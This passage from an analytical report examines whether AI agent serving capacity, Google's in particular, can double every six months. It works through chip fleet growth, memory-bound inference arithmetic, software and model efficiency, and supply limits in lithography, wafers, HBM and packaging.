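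If Blackwell chips deliver only half of what the model predicts and all other chips deliver the full amount, the 2026 fleet would have 4.6 × (0.27 + 0.73 ÷ 2) = 2.9 times the modelled capacity of the 2025 fleet. True growth would be somewhat higher, because the 2025 fleet already contained some Blackwell chips, so its capacity would also be lower than modelled. Serving capacity would still have grown faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6x, but it would have doubled every seven or eight months instead of every five or six. The published interval of 4.2x to 5.1x doesn't cover this kind of error, because it allows only for uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold.

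### Why Epoch AI expects slower growth

The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent serving capacity as those sold a year earlier. Total capacity grew faster, by a factor of 4.6, so its growth will slow unless additions start growing faster.

As a rough extrapolation, if the stock in mid-2025 is counted as 1, it reached 4.6 a year later, so additions over the year were 3.6. If additions grow 3.3x, the next year's will be 3.6 × 3.3 = 11.9, bringing the stock to 16.5. The stock would then have grown 16.5 ÷ 4.6 = 3.6x in that year, or doubled every 6.5 months, which is already slower than Google's slide requires.

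Additions may not keep growing 3.3x either, because the latest hardware change was unusually large. In Epoch AI's model, a GB300 can serve 8 times as much as an H200, but Nvidia's next chip, the Vera Rubin VR200, can serve only about 2.2 times as much as a GB300. The 8x gain spans two product launches, because Nvidia released the B200 between the H200 and the B300. Split evenly, the gain is about 2.8x (√8) per launch, which is still more than 2.2x.

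Nvidia has to sell more chips when each one brings a smaller gain. If its customers moved entirely from GB300s to VR200s within a year, additions could grow 3.3x with 1.5 times as many chips (3.3 ÷ 2.2). Growing 4x, the pace of a six-month doubling, would take 1.8 times as many. Real sales always mix generations, so the full 2.2x gain per chip won't arrive in a single year. Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, so Rubin chips had not contributed to the measured growth.

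### Companies and single sites

Some AI companies have expanded faster than the world total. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its computing power grew about 4x a year because newer chips do more computation per watt. That is a doubling every six months for two years, although it measures computing power rather than serving capacity, and OpenAI started from a much smaller base than Google.

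Leading AI companies have increased their capacity partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of global AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's page listing Josh You's work. If their share is 25%, it can double only twice before they are using every AI chip in the world. After that, their capacity can grow no faster than the global total.

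Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity because performance per dollar improves and shortages can raise rental prices.

The computing power of Broadcom's quarterly TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, but growth over a full year was slower than that pace implies. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the second, with the combined power of 2 million H100s. Epoch AI's earlier sales table lists about 781,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2025, equal to 796,000 H100s. The computing power shipped therefore grew 2.0 ÷ 0.796 = 2.5x in a year, with almost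 the same number of chips. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, it grew only 1.0 ÷ 0.627 = 1.6x.

Amazon added about 132,000 H100-equivalents of its own Trainium and Inferentia chips in the last quarter of 2024 and 388,000 in the last quarter of 2025, 2.9 times as many. These figures exclude the Nvidia chips in Amazon's data centres, and Epoch AI considers parts of the series speculative. The five largest owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Over those seven quarters, the growth factor of their combined stock was 71 ÷ 63 = 1.13 times the world's.

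China's AI computing power reached 2,592 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second) at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to the Bulgarian newspaper report *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (24 часа, 2026). That is growth of 2.46x, close to the 2.6x that Epoch AI found for the world's stock. The report doesn't give the arithmetic precision used to measure the exaflops, so the total is hard to compare with other countries'.

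Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was 80,000 H100-equivalents that month, at Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, and 760,000 in May 2026, at Meta's Prometheus. Construction plans in the same dataset would raise it to 3.7 million by January 2028, at Meta's Hyperion, if the work finishes on time. That implies a doubling about every eight months. At the end of 2025, the largest site had 470,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of a world stock of more than 15 million. A company can break the record simply by putting more of its chips in one place.

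| What grew | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data-centre power, 2024 and 2025 | 3x | 7.6 months |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | about 4x | 6 months |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4x | 6 months |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3x | 7.6 months |
| TPU computing power shipped, Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| China's AI computing power, to September 2026 | 2.46x | 9.2 months |
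| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3x | 7 months |

### Has Google kept to its schedule?

Epoch AI's hardware data cannot show whether Google has met its target, because the target has no published starting level. Epoch AI estimates that Google held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than any other company, but an estimate for a single date does not measure growth.

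Epoch AI's table of 17 sites that Google uses, including some still under construction, provides a rough check on hardware growth. The sites' combined capacity grew from about 940,000 H100-equivalents when Vahdat spoke in November 2025 to 1.63 million at the end of May 2026. That is a 1.74x increase in 6.8 months, while doubling every six months would require 2^(6.8/6) = 2.2x. To make up the difference, better chips, software and models would have had to raise the service obtained from each unit of computing power by a factor of 2.2 ÷ 1.74 = 1.26.

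The construction schedules in the table would bring these sites to 2.65 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, growth of 2.8x in just under 14 months. Google's schedule requires 4.9x over the same period, which would leave a gap of 1.75x (4.9 ÷ 2.8). Worldwide, agent capacity per unit of computing power rose by about as much (1.77x) in the year to mid-2026, not counting software improvements, so Google could plausibly be on schedule. But that gain came mostly from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Google relies mainly on its own TPUs. The 17 sites also held at most a quarter of Google's computing power at the end of 2025, and Google uses some of that for training, so its serving capacity may have grown at quite a different rate.

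## How much more can each chip and each watt serve?

Google's slide calls for serving capacity to grow 4x a year at constant cost and power. Chip performance has grown much more slowly, by about 1.5x a year per dollar and 1.3x a year per watt. Software and models have improved faster, but many of their gains can happen only once.

### Why memory sets the pace

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips serving Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. At four bits (half a byte) each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means most of its weights are divided into groups called experts. Each token uses only a few experts, so only 32 billion weights are active per token.

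Suppose the rack generates text for one user. For each token, it reads 32 billion active weights at 0.5 bytes each, or 16 gigabytes. Its memory delivers 576,000 gigabytes a second, so the read takes 28 microseconds. Each active weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so each token requires 64 billion operations. At the rack's peak of 720 million billion operations a second, those take 0.09 microseconds. The processors therefore spend more than 99% of the time waiting for memory.

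Batching lets many users share each read. The tokens in a large batch use different experts, so the rack reads nearly all 500 gigabytes at every step, but each step produces one token for every user. The rack also reads each user's stored context, about 0.28 gigabytes for an 8,500-token conversation.

gigabytes read per token = 500 ÷ users + 0.28

tokens per second = 576,000 ÷ gigabytes read per token

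The rack's calculation speed sets a second limit. A request with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer takes the rack about 1.5 milliseconds of calculation, two-thirds of it for the prompt. The rack can therefore generate at most about 667,000 tokens a second (1,000 ÷ 0.0015), however large the batch.

| Users at once | GB read per token | Memory limit (tokens/s) | Arithmetic limit (tokens/s) | Tokens/s for each user |
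|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.28 | 109,000 | 667,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.53 | 376,000 | 667,000 | 940 |
| 870 | 0.85 | 674,000 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,740 | 0.57 | 1,015,000 | 667,000 | 380 |

A larger batch produces more tokens up to about 870 users, beyond which it only slows everyone's answers. The table assumes that the rack processes new prompts while it generates answers to earlier ones, using its processors and memory at the same time. This overlap can at most double output, because the longer of the two jobs takes at least half their combined time.

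Real systems fall well short of these peaks. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. It found that the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, and that each step had a further delay of 5 milliseconds. Epoch AI estimates that the rack would realistically produce about 400,000 tokens a second.

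Long contexts reduce output much further. With 25,000-token prompts, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 users. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, a fortieth as many.

### Which gains can repeat?

| Source of gain | Size so far | Room for more |
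|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per weight | 4x less to read at 4 bits than at 16 | Two halvings at most |
| Larger linked groups of chips | Large for the biggest models | Little, unless models grow |
| More and faster memory | 3.5x the size and 2.4x the speed, H100 to GB300 | Repeats with new chips |
| Reuse of stored context | Over 95% of the text in agent tests | Nearly used up |
| Speculative decoding | 1.6x to 2x | Only while processors are idle |
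| Fewer active weights | 31x less arithmetic per weight stored, in Kimi K2.6 | Repeats, but saves little memory |
| Smaller models of equal ability | A large part of a 5x to 10x yearly fall in cost | Repeats until models are too small |

Halving the number of bits in each weight halves the weight data the chips must read, and usually doubles their arithmetic speed too. According to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, Nvidia's Blackwell B200 performs 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 4,500 trillion at 8 bits and 9,000 trillion at 4 bits. The H100 and H200 have no 4-bit mode, so part of the jump from those chips to Blackwell came from adding one. Two more halvings would take each weight from 4 bits to 1, the minimum, and a model's answers can get worse long before that.

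**Larger groups.** Linked chips can share one copy of a model, which leaves more memory for users' context. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. A server with eight B300s has 2.14 terabytes of memory, which leaves 0.74 terabytes for context, or 93 gigabytes per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.02 terabytes, which leaves 18.62 terabytes, or 259 gigabytes per chip. Linking 144 chips would raise that only to 268 gigabytes, because the weights already take up just 7% of the rack's memory. A much larger model would make bigger groups worthwhile again.

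Bigger groups of chips don't help every model. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) found that eight-chip B200 and B300 servers outperformed Nvidia's racks per dollar on MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion weights. The racks cost more, and the software that routes requests around them can become a bottleneck.

**More memory.** The B300 has about 50% more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than the B200. When Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with about 1.6 trillion weights, a B300 server kept about 43 million tokens of context in HBM and a B200 server about 22 million. If each weight takes four bits, the weights fill 0.8 terabytes on either server. That leaves 0.64 of the B200 server's 1.44 terabytes and 1.34 of the B300 server's 2.14, or 2.1 times as much. Chip designers can repeat this gain for as long as memory makers can supply them. But the two servers performed about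 equally well per dollar on this model, except that the B300 produced some extra output at heavy load.

A system can reuse stored context only if each request reaches the chips that hold its session. In one MiniMax M3 test, the operators' software divided the cache into four private parts, and agents' requests often went to a part that didn't hold their session. The system found only 28.8% of the text in the cache, when 96% was possible, so it reprocessed 71.2% instead of 4%, about 18 times as much. Fixing such a fault gives a large gain, but once 96% of the text comes from the cache, further reuse can save reprocessing only the last 4%.

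In **speculative decoding**, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the guesses are right, the chips read the weights once for several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this makes generating tokens about three times as fast at a fixed batch size, but raises total output only 1.6x to 2x because processing prompts takes as long as before. Checking uses processors that would otherwise wait for memory, so the gain disappears when arithmetic, rather than memory, limits speed.

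Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each activate about 3% of their weights for each token. Developers could reduce that share further, but the chips must still hold every weight and read nearly all of them to process a large batch. Other design changes save memory directly. For example, Kimi K2.6 stores its context in compressed form, which greatly reduces how much the chips must read from memory but requires three to four times as much arithmetic for attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones.

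Developers can serve more with each chip and watt by training a small model on a large one's answers (distillation) or by training models to reason more briefly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, or 8.6 times fewer. The cost fell only about threefold, because each token of the newer model cost more.

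Distillation can probably shrink models only so far. Epoch AI expects that models below some size can't have strong general abilities, and notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle. These models also tend to do unusually well on benchmarks, so their scores may overstate how well they can replace larger models.

### What tests on real hardware found

Results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, are the clearest evidence of how much software can do without new chips. In the April 2026 round, the cloud company Nebius ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on Nvidia's GB300 rack 2.7 times as fast as Nvidia's first submission had on the same hardware six months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. Engineers combined small calculations to reduce overhead, processed prompts separately from generating answers, spread the model's expert subnetworks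 over more chips, and had the model predict several tokens at once.

If that pace continued, software alone would multiply output by 2.7 × 2.7 = 7.3 in a year. That is unlikely, because software for new chips starts out immature and the largest improvements come early. Nvidia reported a gain of only 1.5x on the older Llama 3.1 405B, and Intel reported 1.18x on one of its workstation chips. All three gains (2.7x, 1.5x and 1.18x) are the chipmakers' own figures.

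SemiAnalysis's AgentX shows how much the gain from new hardware depends on the model and the load. Its first dataset came from 393 anonymised sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, a B300 using 4-bit numbers delivered 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the H200 was competitive with the B200 on performance per dollar when serving few agents, but fell behind at high load because it ran out of HBM.

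Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt. Its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays coding sessions of up to 200 turns and adds agents until the system can no longer keep up. In the slowest of the test's three tiers, each agent must receive at least 20 tokens a second and wait no more than ten seconds for the first token. The fastest tier requires 180 tokens a second and a wait of at most three seconds.

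A GB300 rack running DeepSeek V4 Pro served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an eight-chip H200 server, according to TechDefused's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 runs 20x more agents per megawatt in AgentPerf*. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system for the test, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and cautions that it may have more room for improvement. If better software doubled the H200's result, the advantage would fall to 10 times. The power figure covers only the GPUs and their high-bandwidth memory, not the CPUs, networking or cooling, so the gain for a whole data centre could be quite different.

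Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra pushes agentic AI performance to new heights* attributes Nvidia's gains per megawatt to linking 72 chips together instead of 8 and to the 4-bit format. Neither change can deliver the same jump again. Nvidia's marketing goes further, with Eassa's *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x* also advertising costs up to 35 times lower. "Up to" figures come from the most favourable point on a curve, so they are poorly suited to estimating a yearly rate.

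Google's TPU 8i also puts more memory close to the processor. Network World reports that it has 384 megabytes of SRAM, very fast memory on the processor, as well as its 288 gigabytes of HBM. The SRAM could hold the context of one 8,500-token conversation with Kimi K2.6 (about 280 megabytes), so most context would still sit in HBM. The larger HBM should raise the number of users each chip can serve with a big model by more than 50%, as it did on the B300. But memory size alone doesn't determine how much Google can serve per dollar or watt.

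### The long-run rates

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation (90% interval: 36% to 66%). At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. But it grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over sales.

Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 therefore scores the same at 4 bits (9,000 × 4 = 36,000) as at 8 (4,500 × 8 = 36,000). This means the trend doesn't count the speed an operator gains by moving to fewer bits. It also leaves out memory, networking and software, so it can miss much of the gain in serving capacity.

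In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.88 times the H100's performance per dollar, compared with 2.33 times for Nvidia's GB300. Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI prices TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's high profit margin. A company that replaces Nvidia chips with its own can save that margin only once, and Google has little left to gain this way because it already relies mainly on TPUs.

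Performance per watt has grown more slowly. In April 2025, Pilz and colleagues estimated that it improved by about 1.34x a year in leading AI supercomputers. The figures for OpenAI in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* imply almost the same rate for 2024 and 2025, since dividing 4x growth in computing power by 3x growth in electric power gives 1.33x a year. Both estimates are rough. Epoch AI rounds the findings of Pilz and colleagues to 2.5x yearly growth in performance and 2x in power, and dividing those rates gives only 1.25x.

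### How far chips are from physical limits

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, called the Landauer limit. It equals Boltzmann's constant × temperature × ln 2, which at room temperature is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

An H100 draws up to 700 watts and performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so each operation takes about 700 ÷ (989 × 10^12) = 7 × 10^-13 joules. That is roughly 250 million times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. A 16-bit operation erases many bits, but even if it erased 1,000, the gap would be about 250,000x. A thousandfold improvement would still leave a gap of about 250x.

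Ordinary silicon will probably hit other limits much sooner. Chips send signals by charging and discharging wires, and a millimetre of wire has a capacitance of roughly 0.2 picofarads. Charging it to 0.7 volts takes about 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.1 picojoules, or 10^-13 joules. A chip 1,000 times as efficient as the H100 would have 7 × 10^-16 joules for a whole operation, enough to charge 0.007 millimetres of wire once. The H100 is more than 20 millimetres across. Engineers can shorten the wires, use fewer bits and lower the voltage somewhat, but transistors leak and make errors if the voltage falls too far.

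A thousandfold gain per watt from hardware alone would therefore need a very different kind of chip. But these limits matter little over Google's five years, because efficiency growing at 1.34x a year would rise only 1.34^5 = 4.3x.

### Can capacity grow 1000x at constant cost and power?

If the hardware rates continue, performance per dollar will take about 17 years to grow a thousandfold (log 1,000 ÷ log 1.49), and performance per watt will take about 24 years (log 1,000 ÷ log 1.34). The table extrapolates both rates and shows how much software and models would have to add to meet Google's schedule.

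| | Constant cost | Constant power |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from hardware | 1.49x | 1.34x |
| Hardware gain over five years | 7.3x | 4.3x |
| Still needed from software and models | 136x | 231x |
| The same, per year | 2.7x | 3.0x |
| Per year, if the deadline is four years | 3.8x | 4.2x |

Software that halves the work for each answer saves both money and electricity, so the same gain counts toward both the cost and power conditions. Gains of 3x a year would meet both conditions in five years. Mark Lohmeyer, a Google infrastructure executive, claims that the company's latest systems do the same work for about half the cost. If that's true and each year's systems halve the cost again, software and models would need to improve only 2x a year to meet the cost condition. The power condition would be unaffected unless energy use per answer also halved.

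Better use of the chips can't raise output 231x. Suppose Google starts with four-bit weights and the 30% bandwidth efficiency that Epoch AI found for Kimi. Perfect software could raise output 1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3x, and one-bit weights could raise it another 4x, if memory remained the only bottleneck. Together, these unrealistic gains would raise output only 13x. The remaining 231 ÷ 13 ≈ 18x would have to come from elsewhere, mainly from models that do less work for each answer.

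Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, in *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?*, estimate that inference has become 3x to 10x more efficient each year, after trying to remove the effects of better hardware and competition on prices. Combined with hardware gains, the low end of that range would give 1.34 × 3 = 4.0x a year per watt and 1.49 × 3 = 4.5x per dollar, just enough for a doubling every six months. The researchers call their estimate a work in progress with significant uncertainty, and the pace would have to continue for five years.

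The literal target is possible on these numbers, but only for a fixed level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues inferred efficiency from the falling price of reaching a given test score. Their estimate therefore indicates how cheaply Google could provide the abilities of its 2025 models in 2030, but it doesn't show that Google could serve its 2030 models a thousand times as widely.

### Cheaper old abilities and costlier new models

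Estimates of how fast the cost of a fixed AI ability falls vary a good deal. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that David Roodman and Luke Emberson found a fall of about 47% a quarter over the past three years. At that rate, what costs $1 at the start of a year costs about $0.08 (0.53^4) at the end, a fall of about 13x. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found falls of 5x to 10x a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found 9x to 900x a year, depending on the test and the score. Epoch AI has since said that this analysis didn't account for reasoning models, which can write far more tokens for each answer, and was probably unusually vulnerable to models that had trained on the test questions.

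Prices are also an indirect measure of capacity. They fall when a company accepts a lower profit margin or a competitor undercuts it, even if its chips produce no more tokens. Most of the 13x probably reflects real efficiency, since margins can't shrink that much year after year. But the 3x to 10x that remains after removing the effects of competition and hardware better indicates how much software and models contribute.

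The newest models, however, reduce how much each chip and watt can serve. Gundlach and colleagues conclude in *The Price of Progress* that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more costly models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many weights as Kimi K2.6, so storing them at the same precision takes 2.8 times as much memory. New uses also increase the work per request. NVIDIA, citing a study of 100 trillion tokens by the model marketplace OpenRouter, reports that the average prompt has grown about fourfold, and that an agentic request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat.

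The choice of model can matter more than several years of better chips. Stewart reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Jason Li of how many agents could run at once on the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027. The chips could run 30 million to 60 million agents with Claude Fable 5, a frontier model from Anthropic, or 1.9 billion with the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is 32 to 63 times as many. If performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year, it would take about nine years to grow 32x (log 32 ÷ log 1.49).

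Suppose Google achieves its thousandfold gain for models with 2025 abilities, but by 2030 its customers mostly want a model that needs 30 times as much computation per task. With the same money and power, Google could then complete only about 33 times as many tasks as in 2025 (1,000 ÷ 30). It could offset some of this loss by sending easy requests to small models and saving the largest for work such as coding, where customers will pay more. To serve the largest models to everyone, it would need many more chips.

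## Can enough chips and memory be made?

Chip factories could keep AI hardware growing at close to its present pace until about 2030, but they can't double it every six months. If all advanced factory capacity went to AI instead of phones, PCs and other products, there would be enough lithography machines for the computing power added each year to double about every ten months. That is an extrapolation from one analyst's estimates. Memory is the tighter limit for now, and few new memory factories will open before late 2027 or 2028.

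An AI chip passes through several specialised companies. Factories use lithography machines to print circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are later cut into chips. Some factories make processors, which the industry calls logic, and others make memory. A packaging plant joins the two into one component, which an assembler builds into a server. According to Epoch AI, the logic leaves the factory about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and is packaged about eight weeks before. Adding production capacity takes far longer than making chips with existing capacity.

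### Lithography machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It shipped 44 standard models in 2025 and plans about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML (2026) intends to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring yearly output to about 85 and then 110. Output would then grow 2.5x from 2025 to 2028, doubling every 27 months.

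Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in October 2026 that this would still not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that some customers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030, and that ASML is looking for ways to build more.

In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel explains why that is slow. Each machine costs $300 million to $400 million and has about 18 near-perfect mirrors. Most of the mirrors come from the German company Carl Zeiss, where Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people do this work. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

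Patel estimates that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines at the time. If the fleet started at 275, ASML's planned additions of 65, 85 and 110 machines would bring it to 535 by the end of 2028, so it would take about three years to double.

### Logic wafers

Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that 3.2 million to 3.5 million wafers from the 3- to 5-nanometre processes were available for chips made in 2025. The nanometre figures are names for manufacturing generations, and smaller ones are newer. Patel says a new factory takes two to three years to build.

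TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June 2026 that demand had outstripped supply and that the company was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes were still short of capacity in September, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

Wei said in October that TSMC had nearly 20 factory projects under way. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that one 3-nanometre factory in Tainan should start mass production in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028. TSMC also expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, but much of that capacity will help AI only indirectly at first. Patel said in March that the 2-nanometre process suited only mobile chips so far, but Apple's move to it frees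 3-nanometre wafers for AI.

Google seems to have run into this limit around the time it adopted its six-month target. Patel says Google asked TSMC for more wafers in late 2025 and learned it could get perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. He calls this a narrative he pieced together from wafer orders and data-centre deals, so it's far from confirmed. He also says Google has to install many Nvidia chips because it can't get enough of its own TPUs made.

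### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the world's HBM, and all three have effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines.

Micron has told investors that customers have claimed much of its 2027 output and that supply could become tighter in 2028, according to Money Morning's *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026). Money Morning is an investor newsletter, and memory makers benefit when buyers expect a shortage. But Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, a chip designer that has to buy memory, also told reporters in Taipei that supply was tight across the industry. She said AMD now plans three to five years ahead with its suppliers, up from one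 or two.

The shortage goes back to 2023, when prices were so low that memory makers lost money. Patel says they built no new factories for three to four years. Prices then rose as AI models began to handle longer texts, which need a larger KV cache. The makers took another three to six months to start building, and the factories take about two years to complete. Until they open, Patel says, the makers lack clean rooms for new machines, so more EUV tools would not help.

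Meanwhile, memory makers are producing as much as they can at existing sites, and Micron has bought an older factory in Taiwan. ASML (2026) says all its memory customers are speeding up their plans, and it expects its revenue from them to rise 75% in 2026.

Ordinary memory is a poor substitute. A wafer holds three to four times as many bits of ordinary memory as of HBM, but a processor has only so much edge along which to connect it. Patel compares what fits in the same stretch of edge, about 13 millimetres:

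HBM4: 2,048 connections × 10 billion transfers a second ÷ 8 bits = 2,560 gigabytes a second

DDR5: 128 connections × 8 billion transfers a second ÷ 8 bits = 128 gigabytes a second

Ordinary DDR5 memory would therefore deliver data at a twentieth of the speed, and the processors would spend even more time waiting for it. This might be acceptable for agents that work overnight, but Patel doubts that many customers want a slower model, because the most valuable work is usually urgent.

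### Advanced packaging

TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, sets the processor and its HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the table combines the year-end estimates that Epoch AI uses for 2023 to 2025 with industry estimates for 2026 and 2027 from *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware). The growth column uses the midpoint of each range.

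| Year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | 2.6x |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 1.9x |
| 2026 | over 106,000 | 1.5x |
| 2027 (target) | 227,000 | 2.1x |

If TSMC meets its target, CoWoS packaging capacity will have grown nearly 16x in four years, or doubled about once a year. Packaging can expand faster than the rest of the supply chain because the process is simpler and its tools arrive sooner. However, those tools used to arrive in three to six months and can now take up to eight.

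Even then, CoWoS supply looks tight in 2027. The research firm DIGITIMES expects customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers that year, or about 180,000 a month, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If capacity rises steadily from 106,000 to 227,000 wafers a month over the year, it will average about 167,000. DIGITIMES expects other packaging companies, mainly ASE and Amkor, to take some of the work on server processors.

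Testing may also become a limit. Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as Hopper chips, and Nvidia's Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long. The amount of test equipment would then have to grow much faster than the number of chips.

Forecasts of high-end AI chip shipments are hard to reconcile. DIGITIMES expects 26 million in 2027 alone. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) expects just over 130 million in five years, an average of 26 million a year. If both are right, shipments can't grow much after 2027, and most further growth in capacity would have to come from better chips. But the two firms may count different products, and forecasters have often underestimated AI demand.

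### Servers

Server assembly is the least documented step, partly because Epoch AI's component data don't extend beyond the chip. A finished rack also needs circuit boards, network equipment and ordinary server processors. Patel says Nvidia checks with its board suppliers, many of them in China, before it commits to higher volumes. Server processors compete with AI chips for TSMC's wafers and packaging, and Patel says TSMC favours the server processors because it considers their market steadier. But neither he nor Epoch AI names assembly as the main limit, and a data centre can be built in less than a year.

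### What held back production in 2025

Epoch AI found that packaging and HBM, more than logic, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. The four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI estimated these shares by converting chip sales into components, using each chip's size, its memory and the share of chips per wafer that work.

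Sold-out suppliers and customers who offer to pay for factories are better evidence of a shortage than the high share of HBM that AI designers buy. HBM has few uses outside AI, so they would buy nearly all of it even if the makers had plenty to spare.

The main limit also changed over the year. It was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. It then became HBM, as the American designers moved to chips with far more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, while the H200 has 141. The designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. New American export controls shut China out of the HBM market in the same period, which left more for these four companies, but that gain can't be repeated.

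### Capacity taken from phones, PCs and games

The supply of AI chips grew quickly at first partly because the factories already existed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the industry made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and that chip factories could switch designs easily. A company that wanted more AI chips could outbid a phone maker for wafers instead of waiting years for a new factory. Once AI chips have taken all the wafers they can, their supply can grow only as fast as total wafer production.

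AI chips used 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, which left room for about 3.1 doublings (log2(1 ÷ 0.12)) before they took the whole supply. Much of that room is probably gone. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 61,000 advanced logic wafers. He expected companies to install roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026, which would need about 1.2 million wafers, or 36% of the 2025 supply. That would leave room for about 1.5 doublings.

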